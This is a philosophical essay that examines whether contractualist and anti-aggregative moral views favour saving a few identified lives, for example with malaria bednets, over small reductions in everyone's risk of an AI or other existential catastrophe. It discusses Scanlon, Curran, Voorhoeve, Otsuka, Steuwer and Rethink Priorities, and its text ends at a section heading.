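# Contractualist and anti-aggregative objections to putting existential risk before saving lives

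## What do contractualism and the rejection of aggregation say?

A donor can spend a fixed sum on either antimalarial bednets or research on preventing an AI catastrophe. The bednets would save a few children's lives. The research would lower everyone's chance of dying in such a catastrophe by only a tiny amount, but because it would do so for billions of people, it may well save more lives in expectation.

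Utilitarians think we should produce as much well-being as we can, so for them the multiplication more or less settles the question. Some moral philosophers disagree. They object to aggregation, which means adding together different people's claims so that many small ones outweigh a large one. Since nobody gains much from a tiny cut in risk, they suspect that the children's claims take priority. The dispute matters for all work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future). Much of it concerns one theory, the contractualism that the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

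### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's contractualism is a theory of what makes acts wrong, or at least of what makes them wrongs against other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks general rules of conduct that no one could reasonably reject if everyone were informed, under no pressure, and looking for rules they could all agree on.

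Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has applied contractualism to charitable giving, stresses that the theory differs from others in how it explains wrongness. Most moral theorists would accept that wrong acts are the ones we cannot justify to others. Scanlon thinks these acts are wrong because we cannot justify them, whereas a utilitarian thinks we cannot justify them because they do less good than we could have done.

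Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how her burden compares with the burdens others would bear under the alternatives. Even if a principle burdens her heavily, she cannot reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden someone else more. Gratuitous cruelty is wrong even if the victim does not actually protest, because she could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

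Scanlon also limits which reasons count. A reason must be personal, meaning tied to an individual's well-being, claims or status, and each individual objects only on her own behalf. Five people who object to a principle therefore cannot combine their objections into one larger one. If a lifeguard leaves five swimmers to drown, each can object to being left to drown herself, but not to the deaths of the other four. Personal reasons need not concern well-being, though. Someone can object to a rule that assigns burdens by race, even if a random draw would have burdened somebody else just as heavily, because the rule fails to respect her as a person. Scanlon relies on reasons like this when he discusses cases where numbers seem to matter.

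His own illustration is the Transmitter Room. Jones, a technician, has touched exposed wires in the room that is broadcasting the World Cup final, and he is getting very painful shocks. A bystander can free him only by cutting the power, which would interrupt the match for several minutes for millions of viewers. Rethink Priorities runs the case through the test with four candidate principles:

- do whatever makes things go best;
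- do whatever helps the most people;
- prevent serious harm unless doing so brings misfortune to others;
- prevent serious harm to a few even at the price of minor inconvenience to many.

Jones can reject any principle that leaves him on the wires, because he would remain in agony, while freeing him would make each viewer miss only a few minutes of football. No viewer has a personal reason strong enough to reject the principle that would free him, which puts serious harm ahead of minor inconvenience. The number of viewers makes no difference, because even if there were a billion, each would still miss only a few minutes.

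A claim is one person's moral call on your help, and it is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose. Jones has a strong claim, each viewer has a weak one, and the contractualist satisfies the strong claim however many weak ones compete with it.

Someone can accept all of this without claiming that rescuing Jones produces the better outcome. Emma Curran gives an example in Curran (2025), *Longtermism and aggregation*. A bystander can pull a lever to stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but doing so will make every passenger somewhat late. Curran allows that, with enough passengers, the man's death might be the better outcome, but holds that it would still be wrong not to pull the lever. She sets aside the alternative view that no amount of lateness adds up to an outcome as bad as a death, partly because she finds it implausible. She objects instead to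 inferring that one ought to do something because it would be best. An opponent of aggregation can therefore accept the donor's arithmetic, agree that the AI research does more good in expectation, and still deny that the donor ought to fund it.

### Why refuse to add?

The case against aggregation rests largely on intuitions about Jones and the man on the track, but philosophers have also offered reasons. John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A patient who accepts a painful operation for the sake of later health bears the pain and also gets the benefit. But when one man dies and a million passengers each gain a few minutes, the man who dies gets none of the benefit. No one suffers all million delays, either. Curran argues that speaking of one enormous claim against lateness invents a being who would experience all of it.

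No one suffers the sum of different people's harms, but it is less clear that the sum therefore has no moral weight. A utilitarian can agree that when a million people are each slightly late, nobody is a million times late, and still insist that each delay counts.

Frances Kamm appeals to respect for the person with most at stake. She thinks that considering sore throats or late arrivals when deciding whether a man lives fails to take seriously what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about how much this respect demands. Some think the rescuer should not consider the small claims at all, while others think only that they should not be part of her reason for refusing the large one. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2017) draws on the same idea and proposes counting a person's claim only if you could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of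 the strongest competing claim. It is easy to sympathise with someone who wants to keep the use of her legs even though a stranger will die, but hard to sympathise with someone who wants her headache cured even though a stranger will die.

### Full, partial and no aggregation

Francis (2024) distinguishes three positions in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Under full aggregation, harms and benefits always add up, so curing enough headaches outweighs saving a life. Under no aggregation, the strongest individual claim wins, however many weaker claims oppose it, so a rescuer must spare one person two broken legs rather than spare a million people one broken leg each. Under partial aggregation, many lesser harms can outweigh a graver one if they are not trivial by comparison, so enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can.

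The attraction of partial aggregation is that it fits two judgments which Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, reports as widespread: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, and that we should save one from death rather than any multitude from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's rule for reaching both, which he names Aggregate Relevant Claims, comes down to four steps:

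1. Give each person a claim as strong as the harm she would suffer without help.
2. Find the claims that compete, meaning those that no single act can satisfy together.
3. Compare each claim with the strongest claim competing against it. If it is strong enough by that comparison it is a relevant claim. If not, drop it.
4. Add up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and choose the act that satisfies the larger total.

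Suppose, for illustration, that death has a strength of 100, permanent confinement to bed 50 and a sore throat 0.01, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Three people facing permanent confinement to bed then outweigh one facing death, by 150 to 100. Sore throats fall far below the threshold of 10, so even a billion of them count for nothing, whereas under full aggregation 10,001 would outweigh the death. The outcome depends heavily on the threshold, which the four steps do not set. Voorhoeve's test of sympathy is one attempt to set it.

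The case for allowing some aggregation is strongest where the non-aggregative view gives its harshest results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several examples from Derek Parfit. In one, a woman called Blue and many other people each face a hundred days of pain, and a doctor can spare Blue all hundred days or spare everyone, Blue included, ten. If only the strongest single claim counts, the doctor should spare Blue all hundred, which Parfit thought clearly false. Where the non-aggregative verdict does look right, as when Blue faces a hundred days and the others ten each, he thought the better explanation was that Blue would otherwise be so much worse off than they are. Some contractualists accept the harsh verdicts and keep the theory.

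The philosopher Michael Otsuka has a different worry, about consistency. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, he imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer with three pills. Three of them would each recover both arms from one pill and gain nothing from a second. The fourth, Dan, would recover one arm from his first pill, the other arm from his second and a leg from his third.

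Suppose the rescuer gives one pill to each of the three people other than Dan. Moving one of those pills to Dan would restore one of his limbs but deprive someone else of two, so a rescuer who compares claims pair by pair refuses. She refuses to move a second or third pill for the same reason. But if she compares giving Dan all three pills with giving one to each of the others, Dan has the strongest single claim and ought to get them all, because he would regain three limbs and nobody else would regain more than two. The choices therefore form a cycle in which every option loses to another, and the rescuer has no answer. She could escape by giving up pairwise comparison altogether, but then she could not even say that saving one person's life comes before saving another from paralysis. Partial aggregation does not avoid the problem, since Francis concedes that it produces cycles too.

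### Two lives against one

If the strongest claim wins, it is unclear what to do when the strongest claims are equal. John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer who can save either one stranger or several others should flip a coin. Otsuka (2000) explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* that, on this view, equal concern requires giving each person an equal chance, and the one has no chance if rescuers always save the larger group.

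Scanlon wants to avoid this conclusion without adding claims together. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, examines Scanlon's argument through a case in which Alan needs a whole supply of medicine, Bob and Christine need half each, and anyone who goes without will die. If only Alan and Bob were there, their claims would balance, and the rescuer could save either. If the rescuer still treats the choice as open when Christine is there too, she can object that he is deciding exactly as he would have without her, and so is giving her life no weight. She makes this objection on her own behalf, so it passes the personal-reasons rule. Since one claim was enough to balance Alan's, a further claim must, in Scanlon's words, "have the power to break this tie", and the rescuer has to save Bob and Christine. Scanlon also rejects a lottery weighted two to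 one, arguing that once each person's claim has been given its due weight, there is no reason to leave the result to chance.

Critics suspect that the tiebreaker relies on aggregation after all. Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, so it decides the case only because Bob's claim is on the same side, and that looks very much like adding the two claims together. Otsuka rejects the tiebreaker, and doubts that anyone can reconcile a duty to save the greater number with a principle that considers claims one by one. However, another procedure, leximin, may give the same verdict without aggregation. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, mentions this procedure, which compares the strongest claim on each side, then the next strongest if those tie, and so on. Alan's claim ties with Bob's, and no claim remains on Alan's side to compare with Christine's, so the rescuer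 saves Bob and Christine without adding their claims together.

Doggett doubts that letting the rescuer choose freely between the groups ignores Christine. The rescuer may save her, and must save her if he saves Bob, so her presence makes the same difference as Bob's. Doggett adds that if a fourth patient, Diane, could share the medicine with Bob and Christine, she would not change which group Scanlon's rescuer has to save, yet nobody thinks Scanlon is ignoring her. This seems right, and it leaves Scanlon relying on the conviction, which Taurek denied, that Christine's presence ought to settle which group the rescuer saves.

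If the tiebreaker argument succeeds, it may move contractualists towards partial aggregation. Rethink Priorities imagines a choice between saving Nora from death and saving other people from permanent paraplegia. If there is only one other person, the rescuer should save Nora. If there are two, the second can also complain if the rescuer acts as though he were absent, so the rescuer must respond to him somehow, perhaps with a lottery that heavily favours Nora. With enough people, the rescuer must save them instead of Nora. This extension is weaker than the original argument because the first person's claim never equalled Nora's, so the second person has no tie to break.

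### Claims under risk

In all these cases, the rescuer knows what will happen to whom. Donors seldom do, so the theory needs a way to assign claims when they don't. Suppose a hundred people each hold a numbered ticket. A machine is about to draw one at random, and its holder will die unless a rescuer pays to stop the draw.

On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the act changes their prospects, judged beforehand. The rescuer then faces a hundred claims, each to escape a one per cent risk of death. On the ex post view, claims belong to whoever would end up suffering the harm, even if nobody yet knows who that is. One ticket is certain to come up, so the rescuer faces a single claim against death. Curran explains the difference by how each view picks people out. The ex ante view assigns claims to people under descriptions that refer to the same person however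 the draw goes, such as a name or "the holder of ticket 47". The ex post view uses descriptions like "the person whose ticket comes up", which refer to different people depending on the result.

Scanlon favoured the ex post view in his 1998 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists have since moved to the ex ante view or to a mixture of the two.

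## Why would small reductions in everyone's risk lose to saving a few people?

On the ex ante view, a claim is only as strong as the difference an act makes to one person's prospects. Curran applies this to a choice much like the donor's, in a case called Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. Or he can give the money to AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that risk. Curran admits that the numbers are contrived.

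### Fifty lives against ten

If Arthur does nothing about the AI risk, the expected number of deaths from it is 100,000,000 × 0.000001, or 100. If he funds the research, it is 100,000,000 × 0.0000005, or 50. The research therefore saves 50 lives in expectation and the treatment saves about 10, so anyone who judges by expected lives saved will favor funding the research.

Each citizen's claim depends on how much the donation lowers her own chance of dying, which is 0.000001 − 0.0000005 = 0.0000005, or one in two million. Each patient's chance of dying falls by almost 1, so each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any citizen's. A non-aggregative view compares these claims one pair at a time, and the patient's claim is stronger in every pair.

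Adding more citizens makes no difference. If the same risk threatened eight billion people, Arthur's donation would save 4,000 lives in expectation, but each person would still gain only one chance in two million. It also doesn't matter that there are ten patients, since one would be enough. Curran points out that a non-aggregative view obliges Arthur to treat the patients, so on that view he would act wrongly if he funded the research.

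Her real target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Its defenders Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill give what they call a conservative estimate of 100 trillion people still to come. Curran thinks that most attempts to help those people resemble Arthur's research, because our influence on the far future is so uncertain that we can only slightly improve any one person's prospects. If we may add claims together, the number of future people more than makes up for this, since cutting the risk of death by one in two million for each of 100 trillion people would save fifty million lives in expectation. If we may not add them, that total cannot count in favor of longtermism.

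Longtermists might reply with Greaves and MacAskill's argument that when so much is at stake, ordinary moral objections to doing what is best have to give way. For example, it may normally be wrong to lie, but not when lying to a murderer would save ten people. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) traces longtermism's conflict with anti-aggregative views to this principle. An opponent of aggregation can accept the example, because each of the ten people has a claim to her life that is far stronger than the murderer's claim to hear the truth. But if the stakes are high only because trillions of people would each gain a little, nobody has such a strong claim.

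Heikkinen also shows that the conflict can arise without risk. Lisa can spend a million dollars either on one life-saving treatment or on a foundation that would treat minor ailments for centuries and help at least a million people. On an anti-aggregative view, she should save the life even if she is certain that the foundation would succeed. But risk makes the conflict much more common, because under risk, even preventing deaths amounts to giving small benefits to a very large number of people.

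### Why partial aggregation does not help

A partially aggregative view lets only relevant claims add up, and the claims of the 100 million are too weak to be relevant. On the illustrative scale used earlier, where death had a strength of 100 and a sore throat 0.01, a citizen's claim against a one-in-two-million risk of death has a strength of 0.00005. That is 200 times weaker than the sore throat, so on this view Arthur should ignore it, however many citizens there are.

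Claims against larger risks can count for more. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) describes a choice about five doses of medicine. Bernard needs all five to survive. The doses could instead protect five other people, one dose each. Exactly one of the five will otherwise develop the disease, but nobody knows which. On the ex ante view, Bernard has a claim of nearly full strength, and each of the others has a claim against a one-in-five risk. On a non-aggregative view, Bernard should get the medicine. But if a claim is relevant when it is at least a tenth as strong as the competing claim, the five smaller claims all count, and together they roughly equal his. So a partially aggregative view can take account of risks. The AI research loses because it reduces each person's risk by so little.

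The argument so far assumes that a claim's relevance depends on its strength after discounting for probability. Someone could instead say that any risk of death, however small, is always relevant when other people's lives are at stake. Curran finds this implausible, partly because of the separateness of persons. If we look only at prospects, each citizen gains a tiny improvement in her chances, and nobody experiences the sum of those improvements. Curran thinks that treating them as one large claim repeats the mistake of adding up the delays of a million train passengers. She also suggests that it would be disrespectful to consider such tiny risks when someone else faces a very large one.

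The point about sums seems to prove too much. Nobody experiences the sum of ten people's paralysis either, yet Curran gives ten cases of quadriplegia as an example of harms that it seems appropriate to weigh together against one death. So we can't use this point to decide which claims are relevant. Her argument depends more on a test she takes from Voorhoeve's work.

Voorhoeve starts from the idea that we are permitted to care more about our own lives than about other people's. Nobody has to die so that a stranger can live, even if the stranger's survival would be the better outcome. But it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. When people compete for help, a person who presses her claim could deprive someone else of it. If she has so little to lose that she ought to give way, she may not press her claim, and so it is irrelevant. Curran turns this into what she calls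 the sacrifice test. A claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant against a claim to avoid a larger one only if a person would be permitted to refuse to suffer the smaller harm herself to spare someone else the larger one.

Paralysis passes the test against death, since we may refuse to become paralysed to save a stranger. A headache does not pass. Curran applies the test to small risks with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry is out for a walk when he sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is there, and the child will probably suffocate without Harry's help. The road is fairly dangerous, with poor visibility. Harry can't see any vehicles, but there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him as he crosses.

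Curran expects most people to agree that Harry ought to cross. If so, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death fails the sacrifice test against a claim to avoid a large one. The citizens' claims are then irrelevant to the patients', just as headaches are irrelevant to death, so on the partially aggregative view, Arthur should treat the ten.

She adds in a footnote that people may respond differently to more abstract cases, for instance if Harry could save the child only by entering a lottery with a low risk of death. She is not sure she shares those intuitions. Where they differ from how people treat risk in everyday situations, she would give more weight to the everyday behaviour, especially if we want a theory we can use in practice. This seems reasonable, since people cross busy roads to buy a coffee and so evidently don't treat every risk of death as a grave matter.

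I think the more serious problem is the step from one person to many. Harry should cross on any view, even a utilitarian one, because he gives up a minute fraction of an expected life and probably saves a whole one. Now suppose that ten patients will live only if 100 million people each run a separate one-in-two-million risk of death. Each of them, considering only her own risk, seems to be in Harry's position and ought to accept. But if they all accept, about fifty of them will die to save ten. With headaches, by contrast, nobody ends up with anything worse than a headache, however many people accept one. So one can agree with Curran about Harry and still doubt that small risks of death are irrelevant when there are enough of them. In Curran's own case the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, which makes a difference on the ex post view.

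Francis rejects the step. Suppose there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, while a hundred Texans face certain death, and we can help only one group. Helping the New Yorkers saves 800 lives in expectation, and helping the Texans saves 100. Francis accepts partial aggregation but argues that small risks of death are relevant when weighed against certain death, so the New Yorkers' claims add up and we should save them. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research, which saves fifty lives in expectation rather than ten. Francis mainly objects that the ex ante view gives far too much priority to identified people over statistical ones.

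Norcross (1998) makes a similar appeal to intuition in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. He claims most people accept that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would mean five deaths in expectation. This does not directly contradict Curran, since it concerns which outcome is better, and she allows that we are sometimes obliged not to bring about the better outcome. But it suggests that most people do not intuitively treat small risks of death like headaches.

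Curran accepts that some readers will take her result as a reason to reject anti-aggregative views. She still thinks a plausible theory should not allow us to let the man on the railway track die, and should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but she suggests that no theory may be able to do both consistently.

### Fischer's three steps

In Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue for a similar conclusion from contractualism. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. They ask what a donor could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because the donor gave to existential risk reduction instead. Their argument has three steps:

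1. Contractualism tells us to prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise be certain, rather than a far larger number of comparatively tiny harms.
2. Probabilities work the same way. We should cut a few people's chances of a grave harm rather than make comparatively tiny cuts in many more people's chances of an equally grave harm.
3. Donating to help the global poor cuts several people's chances of dying, while donating to reduce existential risk cuts many more people's chances by a comparatively tiny amount.

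The first step relies on the case of Jones in the transmitter room. If anything, the donor's choice is easier to justify than the bystander's, because causing a harm is generally harder to justify than failing to prevent one. The bystander takes the match away from the viewers, whereas a donor who saves a few lives fails to prevent some small harms. The step requires only that some harms are too small to outweigh a grave one, however many people suffer them. It does not rule out all aggregation, and Rethink Priorities allows that we might spare a million people a shock slightly milder than Jones's before sparing one person a shock like his.

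Anyone who denies the first step must either deny that contractualism protects Jones or reject contractualism. A commenter on the post prefers to reject it, at least for allocating limited resources. The commenter imagines that Mary has a rare disease that will almost certainly kill her, and that a cure would cost a billion dollars. Three dollars from each of 330 million Americans would pay for it. Nobody's claim to keep three dollars comes close to Mary's claim to live, so contractualism seems to oblige everyone to pay. The commenter finds this absurd because the money could do so much else. Fischer replies that he is defending only the conditional in the title. He assumes that most readers will doubt contractualism, and argues that anyone who gives such views some credence probably shouldn't put all their resources into existential risk.

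The second step depends on the ex ante view, which Rethink Priorities assumes is the most plausible form of contractualism. Rethink Priorities measures each person's prospects by expected value. In its example, Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the hour, and two hundred other people each have a 0.01 chance. You can remove Amy's risk or all of theirs, but not both. Helping the two hundred would save two lives in expectation, and helping Amy would save half a life. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, so Rethink Priorities concludes that it probably outweighs theirs.

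As with the shocks, the authors allow that the larger risk does not always win. You might help a thousand people with a 0.49 chance of dying rather than one person with a 0.5 chance. This concession is sensible, but it makes it hard to say where aggregation should stop. If a thousand people at 0.49 outweigh one at 0.5, then presumably enough people at 0.48 outweigh the thousand, and enough at 0.47 outweigh them. Repeating this eventually brings us to risks of one in two million. The contractualist must either break the chain somewhere, which looks arbitrary, or accept that one group can outweigh a second, and the second outweigh Amy, without the first outweighing Amy. Partial aggregation already has this problem with ordinary harms.

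One can deny the second step by rejecting the ex ante view, usually because it seems to put one known person ahead of any number of unknown ones. Or one can keep the ex ante view and hold, like Francis, that all risks of death are relevant to one another. A commenter suggests this as a possible reply to Mary's case, because it would let many small reductions in malaria risk outweigh her death. Fischer welcomes the appeal to relevance. But if even the smallest risks of death are relevant, the two hundred people's claims outweigh Amy's by 2 to 0.5, and the claims of everyone threatened by extinction count too. Fischer therefore needs a threshold that the risk reductions from bednets meet and those from existential risk work do not. He does not say where that threshold lies.

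The third step is empirical. Rethink Priorities cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an extinction-causing asteroid strike and one in thirty for the largest human-made risk other than AI. It adds that people commonly assume efforts to reduce extinction risk might cut it by one part in ten thousand. If that means one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, each person's chance of dying falls by one in 300,000 for the one-in-thirty risk and by one in ten billion for asteroids. Critics can deny this step by arguing that bednets also give each recipient only a small reduction in risk, or that AI risk is much higher than these figures. Fischer and his co-author concede that if AI risk is high enough, and a donor can reduce it by enough, even contractualism favors existential risk work.

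The argument also assumes that the harms are about equally grave. Rethink Priorities accepts that a tiny cut in the risk of something far worse than death could ground a stronger claim than a large cut in the risk of death. One person might face a 0.0002 chance of fifty years of torture followed by death, and another a 0.2 chance of dying now. Halving the second person's risk is a reduction a thousand times larger than halving the first's, but Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim. By expected value alone, that would require the torture and death to be more than a thousand times as bad as death now.

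This may restore a contractualist case for work on AI systems that might cause extreme suffering. Rethink Priorities doubts that this case is strong, because such outcomes require a very specific kind of misalignment and so may be very improbable. It also suggests that contractualists may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, since they aim to justify themselves to others, not to satisfy a formal decision theory. That may be right, but it weakens the second step's account of how strong a claim is. If expected value measures the strength of claims only when the probabilities are large enough, we need some other way to decide which probabilities are large enough.

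### Future people with full claims

Neither argument depends on giving future people less weight. Curran sets aside the non-identity problem, which is that people who owe their existence to a choice can hardly complain that it made them worse off. She assumes that future people have claims to our help, just as living people do. Rethink Priorities also says its conclusion holds even if future people matter as much as present ones. Many contractualists deny that future people have claims at all, so granting such claims favours the longtermist.

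The two arguments nevertheless give different reasons why these claims are weak. Curran attributes the weakness to our limited control over the far future, which is a contingent fact. She grants that her argument doesn't apply to some long-term projects, such as leaving money in a trust that will very probably benefit people later. She also allows that we may have reason to give future people's claims extra weight if those people will be very badly off.

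A further reason, according to Rethink Priorities, is that any particular future person is very unlikely to exist. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so a single couple could combine them in about 700,000 trillion ways. Each possible child has only a minute chance of being born, and so of benefiting from anything we do now. If this is right, it also undermines the claims of the trust's future beneficiaries, however reliable the trust is.

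This reasoning depends on how the ex ante view identifies people. We can be almost certain that someone will be the first child born in 2100, but that description could refer to any of an enormous number of possible people, so the ex ante view does not give whoever fits it a single strong claim. Someone who thinks that the child has a claim, whoever she turns out to be, will not be persuaded by the numbers of sperm and eggs. Curran's argument does not need those numbers, because even a person who is certain to exist gains only one chance in two million from Arthur's donation.

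## What if claims belong to whoever would actually be harmed?

On the ex ante view, the AI research has weaker support because it barely improves any one citizen's prospects. On the ex post view, the claims belong to the people who would actually die without the research. If there are 50 of them, each has a claim to life as strong as a patient's, even though nobody can say who they are. Ten of their claims would balance the patients' claims and forty would remain, so Arthur could fund the research without letting small claims outweigh large ones.

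Curran warns that longtermists who use this defense would have to accept the ex post view's awkward consequences elsewhere, for instance about vaccines that are in every child's interest but will kill a few. But her main reply is that the defense fails for catastrophes.

### Independent and correlated risks

Risks are independent when knowing one person's fate wouldn't help predict anyone else's, as with rare reactions to a drug. A correlated risk harms everyone or no one. Curran compares her original case with a variant in which each of the 100 million citizens independently faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI-related death. About 100 citizens will then die if Arthur funds the treatment. If he funds the research, about 50 citizens and the ten patients will die, about forty fewer people in total.

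Curran notes that the fifty claims in the variant are a simplification. Strictly, there is a claim for every possible victim, and each needs its own discount. The chance that at least 75 citizens die is over 99 per cent without the research and well under 1 per cent with it. So the seventy-fifth victim, whoever that turns out to be, has a claim of almost full strength. The first victim has almost no claim, because someone will die either way. The strengths of the claims add up to fifty.

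In the original case, the catastrophe either kills all 100 million people or does not happen, so no possible outcome contains fifty deaths, or a hundred. Curran therefore considers 100 million claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995 per cent, because the research has only a 0.00005 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe.

| | Independent risks | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Without the research | About 100 citizens die | One-in-a-million chance that all 100 million die |
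| With the research | About 50 citizens die | One-in-two-million chance that all 100 million die |
| Expected lives saved by the research | 50 | 50 |
| Claims for the research | About 50 at nearly full strength | 100 million, each at one two-millionth of full strength |
| Claims for the treatment | 10 at nearly full strength | 10 at nearly full strength |
| Comparing claims one pair at a time | The strongest claims roughly tie, and the research has more of them | Each patient's claim is far stronger, so treatment wins |
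| Partial aggregation | All these claims are relevant, so research wins by 50 to 10 | Curran holds that the citizens' claims are irrelevant, so treatment wins |

In the right-hand column, each citizen's claim is as strong as it was on the ex ante view. If either everyone dies or no one does, the chance that a given citizen dies equals the chance that at least one person dies, so claims are equally strong whether we assign them to named people or to whoever turns out to be a victim.

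Curran has three reasons for thinking that a partially aggregative view should ignore the citizens' claims in the correlated case. First, if the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he expected to save fifty other people. If the risk is correlated, he is almost certain that nobody would die because he treated them, so it seems disrespectful to let such heavily discounted claims count against the patients' claims. Second, since Arthur does not expect anyone to die, she argues that nobody would bear the harm that the combined claim describes. Third, she applies the sacrifice test and argues that it would be wrong to let someone die because saving them would raise your own risk of death by five in ten million.

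The sacrifice test is more convincing here than it was against separate risks. If all 100 million people accepted separate risks, about fifty would die, but if they all accept a correlated risk, almost certainly none of them will. The point that nobody bears the combined harm is weaker here, because the AI catastrophe would kill 100 million real people, whereas nobody on a late train suffers anything worse than a delay, however many passengers there are. Arthur can also offer the ten patients the justification that he had a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million lives, but the two sides disagree about whether that is good enough.

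### How should an ex post view discount unlikely harms?

All this depends on discounting improbable deaths. If they counted at full strength, Arthur would face 100 million claims against ten and would have to fund the research. Some philosophers, such as Zameska (2025) in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, define ex post contractualism as the version that gives a possible harm its full weight whatever its probability. But Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that anyone who drives to the shops might kill an innocent person, and calls it absurd to treat that slight chance as if the death were certain.

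Curran credits Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, with the proposal to discount ex post claims. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells the sequence of cases behind it and adds one of his own. In each of them, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States, and the government can stop the disaster in one of two ways. One has the side effect that Bob Johnson of Florida loses a leg. The other endangers forty million Californians, in a different way each time:

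- **Dust:** a cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel:** a giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random and kill that person.
- **Guns:** a gun points at each Californian, and each gun has a separate one-in-forty-million chance of firing.
- **Gas** (Steuwer's addition): a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian.

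The expected number of deaths is one in every case. In Dust and Wheel, it is certain that exactly one Californian will die, and Otsuka judges that Bob should lose his leg. In Guns, the number of deaths is uncertain, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one, a 26 per cent chance of at least two, and an 8 per cent chance of at least three.

An ex post theorist could say that only guaranteed harms give rise to claims. Steuwer, like Otsuka, thinks this line is morally arbitrary. Suppose a coin toss will benefit one of two people and harm the other, so someone is certain to suffer. If the coin could also land on its edge and harm nobody, the harm would no longer be guaranteed. It is hard to believe that this remote possibility transforms the ethics of tossing the coin.

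Steuwer's solution is to rank the possible victims. In Guns, the worst-off Californian, whoever that is, has a claim against death discounted to 63 per cent of its full strength. The second worst-off has a claim at 26 per cent, the third at 8 per cent, and so on. Together the claims add up to one death, as in Wheel. This method yields Curran's 100 million tiny claims when applied to a catastrophe.

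Steuwer thinks that ex post contractualists should also want to treat two cases alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is spread over the possible outcomes. The philosopher Victor Tadros disagrees. He would rather accept a 75 per cent chance that at least one person dies, including a 25 per cent chance that two do, than the certainty of exactly one death, although one death is expected either way. Steuwer answers that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not someone else dies too. Otsuka seems to agree, at least for the cases he discusses. Francis quotes him as saying that what matters is "simply the expected number who would suffer" the harm, and infers that he might favour saving the many even from a correlated risk. Francis is tentative because Otsuka does not discuss cases where there is only a small chance that anyone suffers.

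The two principles conflict in Gas. After discounting, each Californian's claim is forty million times weaker than a claim against certain death, so Bob should keep his leg. But the expected loss is the same as in Wheel, so if we treat the two cases alike, Bob should lose it. Keeping both principles would require adding up forty million tiny claims, and a contractualist who allows that must explain why the football viewers' claims should not add up against Jones.

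Steuwer rejects the suggestion that a small risk of death differs in kind from a small certain harm, so that we may add up risks of death but not missed football. He does so partly because the ex ante theorist could say the same, which would remove much of the reason for adopting the ex post view. He also argues that the suggestion would give trivial risks too much influence. Suppose we can save either of two strangers, but saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which slightly endangers other people. If tiny risks of death always counted, we would have to save the other stranger for that reason alone. He concludes that the ex post contractualist should permit the release of the gas and stop treating equal expected losses alike.

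Gas has the same structure as an AI catastrophe, so this supports Curran's verdict. She welcomes the result because she thinks an expected loss matters only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen, and so to what we can say in our own defence. Steuwer sees it as a serious problem, because the ex post view then gives less weight to each further victim of a disaster than to the first. The ex post view also neglects statistical lives in cases like Gas, which is the fault its supporters find in the ex ante view.

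Suppose, in a variation on Arthur's case, that the 100 million citizens live in towns of equal size, and each town separately faces a one-in-a-million chance of destruction, which the research would halve. If every town has one inhabitant, the citizens' risks are independent, and on this view Arthur should fund the research. If every town has 10,000 inhabitants, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one town is destroyed, and the research cuts it to about 0.5 per cent. The strongest claim for the research is now about 1/200 as strong as a patient's, so Arthur should fund the treatment. Each citizen's risk and the expected number of lives saved are the same in both versions. The verdict changes only because the deaths would come in larger groups. Curran can reply that Arthur has less to say to the patients when he no longer expects to save anyone. Even so, it is strange that a danger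 would matter less because it would kill more people at once.

Zameska also rejects equal treatment, but his reason may not help Curran. He imagines having to choose between pointing a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person and pulling the trigger once, and destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same, but he thinks we should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people, and if the box is empty, there was never anyone to owe it to. Arthur's citizens resemble the person facing the revolver, since Arthur knows they exist and is unsure only what will happen to them. The argument seems to have more force against the claims of people in the far future, who may never exist.

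### Does relevance come before discounting?

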